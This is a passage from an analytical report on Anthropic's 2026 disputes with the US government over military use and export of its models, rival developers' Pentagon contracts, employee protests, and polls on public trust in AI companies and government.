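Amodei's refusal in February left more room for compromise than the public quarrel suggested. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. He objected that current models are too unreliable to run them, an objection that better models could remove. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability. His objection to mass surveillance rested on democratic values, so better technology would not remove it. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would sue, but offered to supply the Pentagon with Anthropic's models at "nominal cost" until it found a replacement.

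In June Anthropic turned down an informal request to withdraw its models, then obeyed the formal order within hours while calling it a misunderstanding. After more than two weeks of talks, it published four commitments to the government. Anthropic said they combined existing work with new proposals but didn't say which parts were new, so the table treats phrases such as "expanded" and "scaling up" as signs of something new.

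| Commitment | Existing practice | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Let the government test models before release | Nearly two years of such testing, including tests of Fable 5's safeguards | Expanded early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
| Share information about jailbreaks and misuse quickly | Publishing reports on how people misuse its models | Sending officials those reports before publication, and joining a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
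| Provide resources for joint research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams, and computing power for government tests |
| Work towards a common industry standard | Ten weeks of talks on the president's order of 2 June | Contributing tests and tools for a voluntary standard covering all frontier developers |

None of these commitments has a deadline or an amount, and none lets officials veto a release. The first covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic didn't specify who would decide which models qualify. But Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, so they are not entirely voluntary. The staff and computing power will cost the company money, but the list otherwise mostly extends what Anthropic was already doing, so it is weak evidence that the order changed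 the company's direction.

Anthropic also began drafting a method for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

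The first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. A jailbreak scores low if a small model can do the same task, and Anthropic had found in its tests that this was true of the exploit in Amazon's report. The company promised immediate action only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids. Under this scheme, Anthropic could probably have left Fable 5 running on 12 June. A government worried about what the same gap might later expose in a very strong model would want a different scale.

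### Why Anthropic sued in March and negotiated in June

Part of the explanation is legal. A company may lawfully refuse a contract clause, whereas defying the export directive could have brought criminal penalties. Anthropic's compliance in June is therefore poor evidence that it accepted the order. It is harder to explain why the company didn't also ask a court to suspend the directive, as it had with the Pentagon's measures.

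Speed doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic negotiated over the export order in June instead of suing. Judge Lin granted it an injunction 17 days after it sued over the designation in March, and the June talks took 18 days. But a court might have refused to block the export order, which at least one legal scholar thought was easier to defend than the designation. Even if Anthropic had won, it would still have needed the goodwill of the department that tests its future models.

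Anthropic had more revenue at risk in June than in the Pentagon contract dispute. Government agencies provided less than 1% of its sales, while Fable 5 was its best public model and, by its own account, was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The company could withstand a long dispute over the contract much more easily than a long absence from the market.

The demands also differed. The "any lawful use" term conflicted directly with Anthropic's two limits. In June, officials wanted stronger safeguards and closer cooperation. Anthropic already believed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, but it objected to how the Commerce Department had used its power.

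These explanations all predict the same behaviour, so two disputes can't show which mattered most. A demand that Anthropic give up a public principle to keep its best model on sale would be a better test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That would be more than the Pentagon contract was worth, but the figure is his own, and Washington welcomed the sacrifice, so it reveals little about whether the company would defy its own government.

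### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits on the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two match Anthropic's. But the published contract text also lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", so how much the limits restrict the Pentagon depends on how the contract reconciles them with that permission.

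The published clause on weapons prohibits independent use only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Hegseth about the contracts in July, pointed out that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and she asked how officials decide what is appropriate. OpenAI said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes couldn't loosen the limits. Even so, a limit that follows Pentagon policy is weaker than a ban set by the supplier.

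OpenAI also relied heavily on technical protection. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and has security-cleared engineers involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract doesn't cover. Cloud-only supply makes it harder to put a model inside a drone, though a model in the cloud could still help to choose targets. Anthropic, by contrast, had relied on its contract and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that its limits were easier to enforce, even if they were narrower.

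OpenAI said it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update the classifiers that check the Pentagon's requests. Yet Michael had justified Anthropic's exclusion partly by warning that the company might change Claude's behaviour during an operation. If OpenAI described its contract correctly, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a power that it had treated as a national-security threat in Anthropic's hands. Officials may have trusted OpenAI because it had accepted their right to decide among lawful uses. In that case, they objected mainly to Anthropic's terms or attitude, and less to its technical control.

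Within days OpenAI asked for more restrictions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Fortune (2026). On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. Amodei had given surveillance using purchased data as his main example of what existing law allows.

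The new clause may still not cover information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally while targeting someone else, because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". OpenAI said the deal excluded Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a "new agreement". Axios reported that Altman called this "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement.

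Three days after punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon had nevertheless granted OpenAI something close to one of Anthropic's two demands. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any company narrower terms that he hadn't offered Anthropic in February. If he had, the punishment would look less like a response to the limits themselves and more like a response to Anthropic's defying him.

### Other rivals' terms

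Other developers accepted the "any lawful use" term or something close to it, on terms that differed where they are public.

| Developer | Agreement | Permitted uses | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | "All lawful use" | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | All lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance | OpenAI keeps control |
| Google | Late April | "Any lawful government purpose", with non-binding wording on weapons and surveillance | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
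| SpaceX (including xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | Mostly undisclosed |

Google's contract is probably the weakest of those whose wording is partly known. It states that Google's technology "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

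### Deterrence or opportunity?

If the exclusion deterred other developers, those still holding out should have given way sooner after seeing it. xAI can't be an example because a defence official confirmed its agreement four days before the exclusion, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon was already threatening Anthropic by then, which could have influenced xAI, but so could the business on offer. Until xAI's agreement, Claude had been the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems.

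OpenAI signed a few hours after the exclusion. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI was already negotiating with the Pentagon. The ultimatum to Anthropic may have sped up those talks, but OpenAI had no time to learn how much damage the punishment would do. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every developer the same contract terms.

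OpenAI said it signed because the military needed strong AI and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the developers. It didn't mention the business it stood to gain, but companies rarely do when they explain such deals. The timing fits commercial opportunity at least as well as it fits fear. The later amendment suggests that OpenAI was also worried about its customers and staff.

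Google fits the deterrence prediction best. In February, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. But two months after Anthropic's exclusion, it signed a contract with fewer protections than OpenAI's. Nolan noted that Google could defend the decision by citing the legal and business risks of refusing.

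But Google had been moving towards military work for some time. In February 2025 it removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It could also consistently leave a contest to build drone swarms and sell a general-purpose model to the same customer. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to join "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, which suggests that it felt less exposed acting alongside others.

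The number of suppliers also changed the bargaining. When Anthropic refused in February, the Pentagon had one other developer ready for its classified systems. By May it had agreements with eight companies, so another refusal would have affected it very little. Google may have received weaker terms than OpenAI because it signed later and had less leverage. Competition could have had that effect even if the government had not punished Anthropic.

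Warren was concerned that officials were using the May agreements to pressure Anthropic, citing a newspaper report that officials hoped the deals would make the company drop its objections. The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers so that it wouldn't depend on one, though officials could have had both motives.

The theory also predicted that smaller rivals would move most, but the May list is a poor test of this because most of the companies on it are very large. Reflection, a start-up, hadn't publicly released a model, so it had no established limits to give up.

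Microsoft objected to Anthropic's designation, which is evidence against the idea that companies were too frightened to do so. On 10 March Microsoft (2026) asked Judge Lin to pause the designation, and wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put machines in a position to start a war. Less than two months later Microsoft was on the Pentagon's list. It had phrased its objections carefully, affirming the military's need for good technology and asking only for time to negotiate. It also sold the Pentagon products containing Claude, which it would have had to rebuild if the designation stood.

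Microsoft warned the court that companies "will change the way they approach" their business relationships if the government can suddenly exclude one component of a shared product, but it didn't report making such a change itself. Warren asked Hegseth whether talks with any other company had failed, and why. The answer would help correct the most serious bias in this evidence, which is that a list of agreements omits companies that declined privately.

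### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the companies as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In Axios' account officials could veto a company's access, whereas in OpenAI's they only received a list of names.

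OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement, saying such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept good tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. But it accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. According to Axios, CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

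OpenAI's agreement looks like deterrence because it came so soon after the June order. The government had just shown what an order could do, which made its request much harder to refuse. But OpenAI also had little to lose by agreeing. Its existing customers kept their models, whereas Anthropic had to take Fable 5 away from people who had started to rely on it. Even a small risk of a sudden shutdown could make a two-week delay worthwhile.

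The government also had reason to treat Sol cautiously, regardless of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, and reported that it was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos model on one test of hacking ability while using about a third as much output. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI linked the delay to the president's order of 2 June, which required agencies to develop a way to vet models before release. Fortune (2026) noted that this system did not yet exist.

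A rule based purely on capability doesn't easily explain why the preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI also reported strong improvements in hacking for all three models in the preview, so officials may have worried that Terra was better at hacking than its general performance suggested. Or OpenAI may have found it simpler to release the three together.

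OpenAI said that it had staged the release at the government's request and that this was not its preferred way to release a model, so the request clearly changed what it did. A cautious developer might still have staged the release without being asked, since Anthropic had limited the earlier Mythos model to selected organisations in April, before any export order. Nothing OpenAI published shows whether it would have refused the same request in May.

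### Letters, a court brief and a resignation

Employees at Google and OpenAI began organising before the government punished Anthropic. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their employers to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. An early count by The Decoder found nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total later passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March.

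The signatures show that Anthropic's limits had support well outside the company. They don't measure how widespread that support was, because people chose whether to sign, and employees who didn't may have agreed but feared for their jobs, had no opinion, or wanted to help the military. Some protesters had wider aims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, worker groups wrote to Google, Microsoft and Amazon demanding openness about contracts with immigration agencies as well.

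A smaller group went further. Hours after Anthropic sued, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting it. The brief had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The signatories were evidently not silenced, although someone as senior as Dean can speak with less risk than a junior engineer on a visa.

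The dispute led to at least one resignation. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the Pentagon deal. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly that OpenAI had rushed the deal, which Altman had already admitted.

OpenAI strengthened its contract within days of the protests, but customers were also deleting ChatGPT at the time, so the change can't be credited to employees alone. Google's staff had less success. More than 560 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a classified deal, and reports of the deal appeared hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand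 signatures. Another, Alex Turner, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, and called it "shameful".

In 2018 a petition signed by thousands, along with several resignations, helped persuade Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't even know about the new contract because Google hadn't clearly told them. Both are critics of the company and one is anonymous, but their accounts suggest that accepting the Pentagon's terms would now lead to fewer resignations and less internal conflict, so it would take less fear of punishment to make Google accept.

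Open letters are also a poor measure of whether people change jobs. To find out whether refusing helped Anthropic recruit, researchers would need to compare how often people joined and left each developer before and after February. The most useful figure would be how many people with offers from both Anthropic and a rival chose Anthropic. Total hiring would be much less useful, because a company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year will hire quickly whatever people think of its principles.

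### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei wrote a memo to Anthropic's staff within hours of the events of 27 February, and it leaked on 4 March. In it, he called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Calling the employees gullible annoyed several people who had sympathised with Anthropic, because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's limits.

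According to The Decoder, Amodei also told staff in the memo that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. The memo is good evidence of what he was prepared to tell employees in private, and it suggests that he saw the punishment as political from the first day. It is weak evidence of the government's motives, because he was guessing at them and addressing employees whose loyalty he needed.

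On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views" and was already out of date. He didn't withdraw its claims individually, so it is unclear which he still believed.

The leak came at a bad time for the negotiations. That week Amodei had told an investor conference that Anthropic would try its "very best" to resolve the dispute, and The Information thought the memo would make a compromise harder. On the morning of 4 March Michael had still described the two sides as very close to a deal. After Amodei apologised the next day, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. The memo may well have helped to end the talks, but it can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed on 3 March.

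### Foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff

The export directive also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so some of them may have lost access overnight to a model they had helped to build. Anthropic didn't say in its statement how many people this affected or what work they had to stop.

The damage would depend on where those people worked. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. If 30 of 100 people on such a team were foreign nationals, those 30 would have lost access to the model in the same week the company needed to repair the safeguards. The remaining staff could still have trained the new classifier, but probably more slowly.

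Companies in other industries that handle export-controlled technology use "technology control plans" to manage which foreign employees may have access to it, according to Just Security, which argues that AI developers could adapt the method. Testing needs particular care, because an evaluation of a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons could reveal controlled information to whoever runs it. Lutnick's order took effect at once, which left no time to set up such a system. A few weeks' notice, or an exemption for vetted staff, would have let the government restrict foreign customers without locking out people who could help fix the model.

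## Surveys: whom the public trusts when company and government clash

The employees who signed letters supporting Anthropic chose to speak up, so their views may not represent the public's. Opinion polls are more representative because they also include people who have no strong view. In most polls on the February dispute, more Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon. But someone can think a company is right in a dispute without trusting it. Someone can also trust one AI developer and still believe that AI companies in general shouldn't decide how the military uses AI.

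### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

The earliest poll measured reactions to Hegseth's threat before he carried it out. Morning Consult, a survey firm, questioned 1,976 adults online on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum and the day before Amodei publicly refused. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, commissioned the poll, and Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports the results.

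Other pollsters followed in March. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,251 likely voters by the firm Data for Progress. Demand Progress campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters. Robbins (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people for the communications agency Team Lewis but gives few details of its method.

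The table shows the percentage on each side. A dash means that the sponsor's summary gives no figure.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Question in brief | Company's side | Government's side | Democrats on company's side | Republicans on company's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February | May companies restrict their AI, or must they give the military full access? | 53 | 29 | 58 | 43 |
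| Same poll, people aware of the dispute | 25 February | Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary for national security? | 50 | 35 | 57 | 39 |
| Demand Progress | 6–8 March | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53 | – | – | – |
| Same poll | 6–8 March | Should it be able to do so to analyse citizens' personal data? | 66 | – | – | 52 |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47 | 31 | 78 | 14 |
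| Robbins | March | Do you approve of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | 24 | 48 | – | – |

The ITIF question about overreach is reported with two different results, 50% to 35% and 47% to 29%. According to Morning Consult's memo, the 50–35 split covers only people who were aware of the dispute. The 47–29 split appears without that restriction among results for all adults, so it almost certainly describes the whole sample. ITIF's press release, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), attributed the 50% to "Americans", which probably started the confusion.

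In that sample, 56% of people had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". If Morning Consult counted the other 44% as aware, the two pairs of figures imply that about 45% of the less informed majority called the penalty overreach and 24% called it necessary, with nearly a third undecided. On that assumption, the better informed people were slightly more likely to call it overreach (50%) and much more likely to call it necessary (35%). So there is no sign that hearing about the dispute won people over mainly to Anthropic.

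Change Research got around low awareness by describing the dispute before asking about it. This gets an answer from nearly everyone, but the answers of people who knew nothing beforehand mostly reflect their reaction to the description.

### How the wording moved the answer

Demand Progress asked two questions about compelled access to AI, which differed mainly in what the government wanted the AI for. Opposition was 53% for military operations and 66% for analysing citizens' personal data. Anthropic's dispute involved both weapons and surveillance, so a pollster could raise or lower measured support for the company by choosing which to mention.

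Support also fell when questions became more specific. In the ITIF poll, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. Only 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, when the alternative was full military access. Support fell from 65% to 43% among Republicans and from 73% to 58% among Democrats.

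Change Research first asked about a company and the military in general, and included a compromise option. The company should decide, said 42% of respondents, while 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless and 23% chose the compromise. When the firm then asked about Anthropic and Hegseth without that option, support rose by 5 points for the company's side and by 14 for the government's. Many people who sided with Hegseth may have preferred a negotiated settlement, which is roughly what OpenAI later got.

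A few words can greatly change how people answer questions about surveillance. In the ITIF poll, 54% of adults called AI-powered "mass surveillance" too dangerous and 30% called it necessary. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, asked about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and found 45% in favour and 44% against. Republicans leaned against surveillance under the ITIF wording (45% to 40%) but favoured it under Quinnipiac's (61% to 23%).

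No pollster seems to have given the public the Pentagon's full argument. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth wanted companies to support national defence "without conditions". In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and that the government had then "blacklisted" it. Neither description mentions that the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, stressed that point and argued that Anthropic already had the protection it wanted because mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Amodei disagreed because he thought existing law allowed some surveillance that AI makes possible. A fair question would have to include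 both arguments, and would probably produce a closer result.

Team Lewis got the opposite result from the other pollsters, with twice as many people approving of the supply-chain-risk label as disapproving. In the same survey, 38% thought that restricting the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness, while 14% thought it would weaken it. The label may have sounded like a technical safety finding to people who didn't know why it was applied. In the ITIF poll, 30% were unsure what they thought of such designations. Yet 56% of Team Lewis's respondents worried at least somewhat that the case could discourage companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses. As few as 4% of the sample could have both approved of the label and had this worry. Without the full questions and a party breakdown, the survey is not strong enough evidence to overturn the others, but it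 shows that public support for Anthropic depended on what pollsters asked.

Poll sponsors matter mainly because they choose the questions. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. In that poll, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Pentagon policy already includes that principle in some form, so the result is little help in judging who was right in February. Demand Progress's headline also goes further than its main questions, which were about whether the government should be able to compel companies and didn't mention any plan of Trump's.

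### Party loyalty

Democrats and Republicans disagreed far more when a question named the people involved. Among ITIF poll respondents who were aware of the dispute, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said penalising Anthropic was overreach, a gap of 18 points. Two weeks later, Change Research found a 64-point gap on whether to side with Anthropic.

In the meantime, Trump had denounced Anthropic in his post of 27 February, and some Republicans may have changed their minds as a result. But Change Research also named Hegseth in its question, and it polled registered voters instead of all adults. Demand Progress's poll also came after Trump's post. Its question about the principle named neither Anthropic nor Hegseth, and 52% of Republicans still opposed compelled access to analyse citizens' data. The party gap therefore probably reflects loyalty to the people in the dispute more than disagreement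 about surveillance.

People also sided with the government for reasons other than loyalty. Trump voters who commented in the Change Research survey often said that a company that takes a defence contract should let the government use its product freely. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers to eat right-handed. People from military families favoured Anthropic by 44% to 35%, although they might have been expected to side with Hegseth.

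These results weakly support the prediction that people's opinions of the dispute would depend more on their party than on how fair they thought the procedure was. None of the pollsters asked whether people thought officials had explained their reasons or given the company a fair hearing, so nobody has tested the procedural-justice explanation directly.

### Trust in Anthropic

Claude's surge in app downloads, which The Philadelphia Inquirer treated as a sign of a better reputation, may reflect curiosity. The closest measure of trust is an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, which asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". More than three quarters did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), and 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman, according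 to Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026). So young adults trusted Amodei, who had refused the Pentagon's terms, slightly less than Altman, who had accepted them.

Some of them may not have known who Amodei was, but that is only part of the explanation. In June, the polling firm Verasight found that 51% of Americans had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT, and that only 9% had used Claude in the past 30 days. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who is not a celebrity either, did best of the nine executives, with 35% trusting him.

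Young adults also tend to share Anthropic's worries about military AI. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, and opposed AI's use in surveillance by 58% to 36%. If most people in that age group also distrust Amodei, many must agree with the company's stand without trusting its leader.

Nobody had asked the August survey's question before February, so the survey can't show whether the refusal built trust. Amodei might have been trusted even less before then. Some people did respond as the theory of costly signals predicts. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a 62-year-old Democrat from Ohio said that hearing about Anthropic's refusal "made me more positive about them than any of the others". But Slingshot chose which comments to quote, so the quotes don't show how common that reaction was.

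Anthropic's reputation could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the government. In February, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. People who followed the news closely could have seen it keep one principle and abandon another, so even a perfectly timed poll of trust in Anthropic would have combined reactions to both decisions.

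### Who should decide about AI

In the ITIF poll, 53% wanted companies to be able to restrict their AI, but only 14% named AI companies as the institution they most trusted to make decisions about it. So at least 39% wanted companies to have this power but didn't name them as most trusted. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, the military tied with AI companies at 14%, and 25% weren't sure. Respondents could name only one institution, so the poll doesn't show how many trusted AI companies to some extent.

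Other surveys suggest that this number is low. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, before either dispute became public. Only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build, and 71% wanted regulation, according to the Chinese site 新浪网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). A later Quinnipiac University poll, published on 30 September, found that 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. In the March survey by Team Lewis that Robbins described, 36% agreed that AI companies were trustworthy and 23% disagreed. Team Lewis asked about companies rather than their leaders, and about four in ten of its respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, whereas nearly all of Quinnipiac's took a position. The difference between the two results is therefore not evidence that trust fell sharply over the summer.

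Americans don't have much more confidence in the current administration on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Only 40% of Republicans approved, although 77% approved of his performance as president. Most of the other Republicans were unsure, which suggests that many of his supporters had not yet formed an opinion on AI policy.

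Yet people want government to do more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said it wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and in September 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. In polling on 10 and 11 June, just before the export order, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *美媒最新调查* (2026) reported that three quarters of young adults in the CNBC survey wanted the federal government or independent experts, rather than the companies, to regulate AI.

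Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, but this doesn't show that they supported either side. Although Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cited the figure to argue that the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" ran counter to public opinion, someone who wants the government to write the rules might also think that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Supporting safety standards, which apply to every developer, also doesn't mean approving of the June order, in which Lutnick restricted one company's models without publishing a standard.

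### Before and after February and June

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best repeated measure. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,241 of them again between 16 June and 19 July.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks government regulation of AI is too light | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
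| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Opinions on regulation and on AI's overall effect changed too little to distinguish from chance. The survey did detect a large change in opinion on data centres, so it would probably have detected a change of that size on the other questions. Quinnipiac also found little change, with 55% of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March and 53% in September. The share was 44% in April 2025, but the rise can't be tied to the Pentagon dispute because there was no reading between then and March.

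Both surveys draw their samples at random, so they represent the public better than most surveys do. But they asked about AI in general, and people could have lost a lot of trust in the Pentagon or gained some in Anthropic without changing their minds about whether AI will harm the country.

Annenberg questioned about half of its first sample by 1 March and the rest from 9 March, so most of the first group answered before Anthropic's exclusion and all of the second group answered after it. In summer, half answered while Fable 5 was offline and half after its return. The published report combines the halves. If Annenberg assigned people to them at random, comparing them would show whether either event changed views on regulation, though only a difference of more than about 7 points could be distinguished from chance.

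No published poll seems to have covered the June suspension. The AI Policy Institute questioned 1,023 likely voters on 18 June, six days after the order, but *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) deals only with AI chip exports. Two thirds of those voters prioritised keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries over faster innovation, while 21% chose innovation. They might well have sympathised with Lutnick's stated aim, but the poll doesn't show whether they would have accepted cutting off Canadian engineers and French hospitals as well.

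A second round of Anthropic's own survey, with about 52,000 respondents, could detect a change of one percentage point in the share of people who trust AI companies. It would need separate questions about Anthropic, OpenAI and the government, because a gain for one developer could cancel out a loss for another in the overall figure.

Current evidence suggests that more Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon in early March, at least when pollsters described the dispute as one over surveillance and weapons. There is no good evidence that either the exclusion or the suspension made people trust Anthropic more.

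### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment on a conflict between an AI developer and its government. The closest academic work, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), concerns general attitudes to AI and support for military AI in nine countries.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 2,000 people a short account of a developer that refuses a government demand and loses its contracts. A random half would read that the refusal cost the company a lot of money, and the other half that the company gained enough new customers to make up the loss. In a separate random split, half would read that officials had explained their reasons and heard the company's side before acting, and half that officials had announced the penalty on social media. Everyone would then say who was right, how much they trust the company,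 and how much they trust the government.

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about 4.4 points would be large enough to rule out chance. If reading about the cost raised trust in the company, that would support the costly-signal theory. If it only made more people say the company was right, the theory would explain sympathy but not trust. Researchers could also describe an invented company and unnamed officials to half of the sample, and name Anthropic, Trump and Hegseth to the rest, to measure how much of the party gap comes from the names. Reactions to a paragraph may fade within days, so researchers would need to ask the same people again a few weeks later.

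## Accountability: who can check an action against one developer

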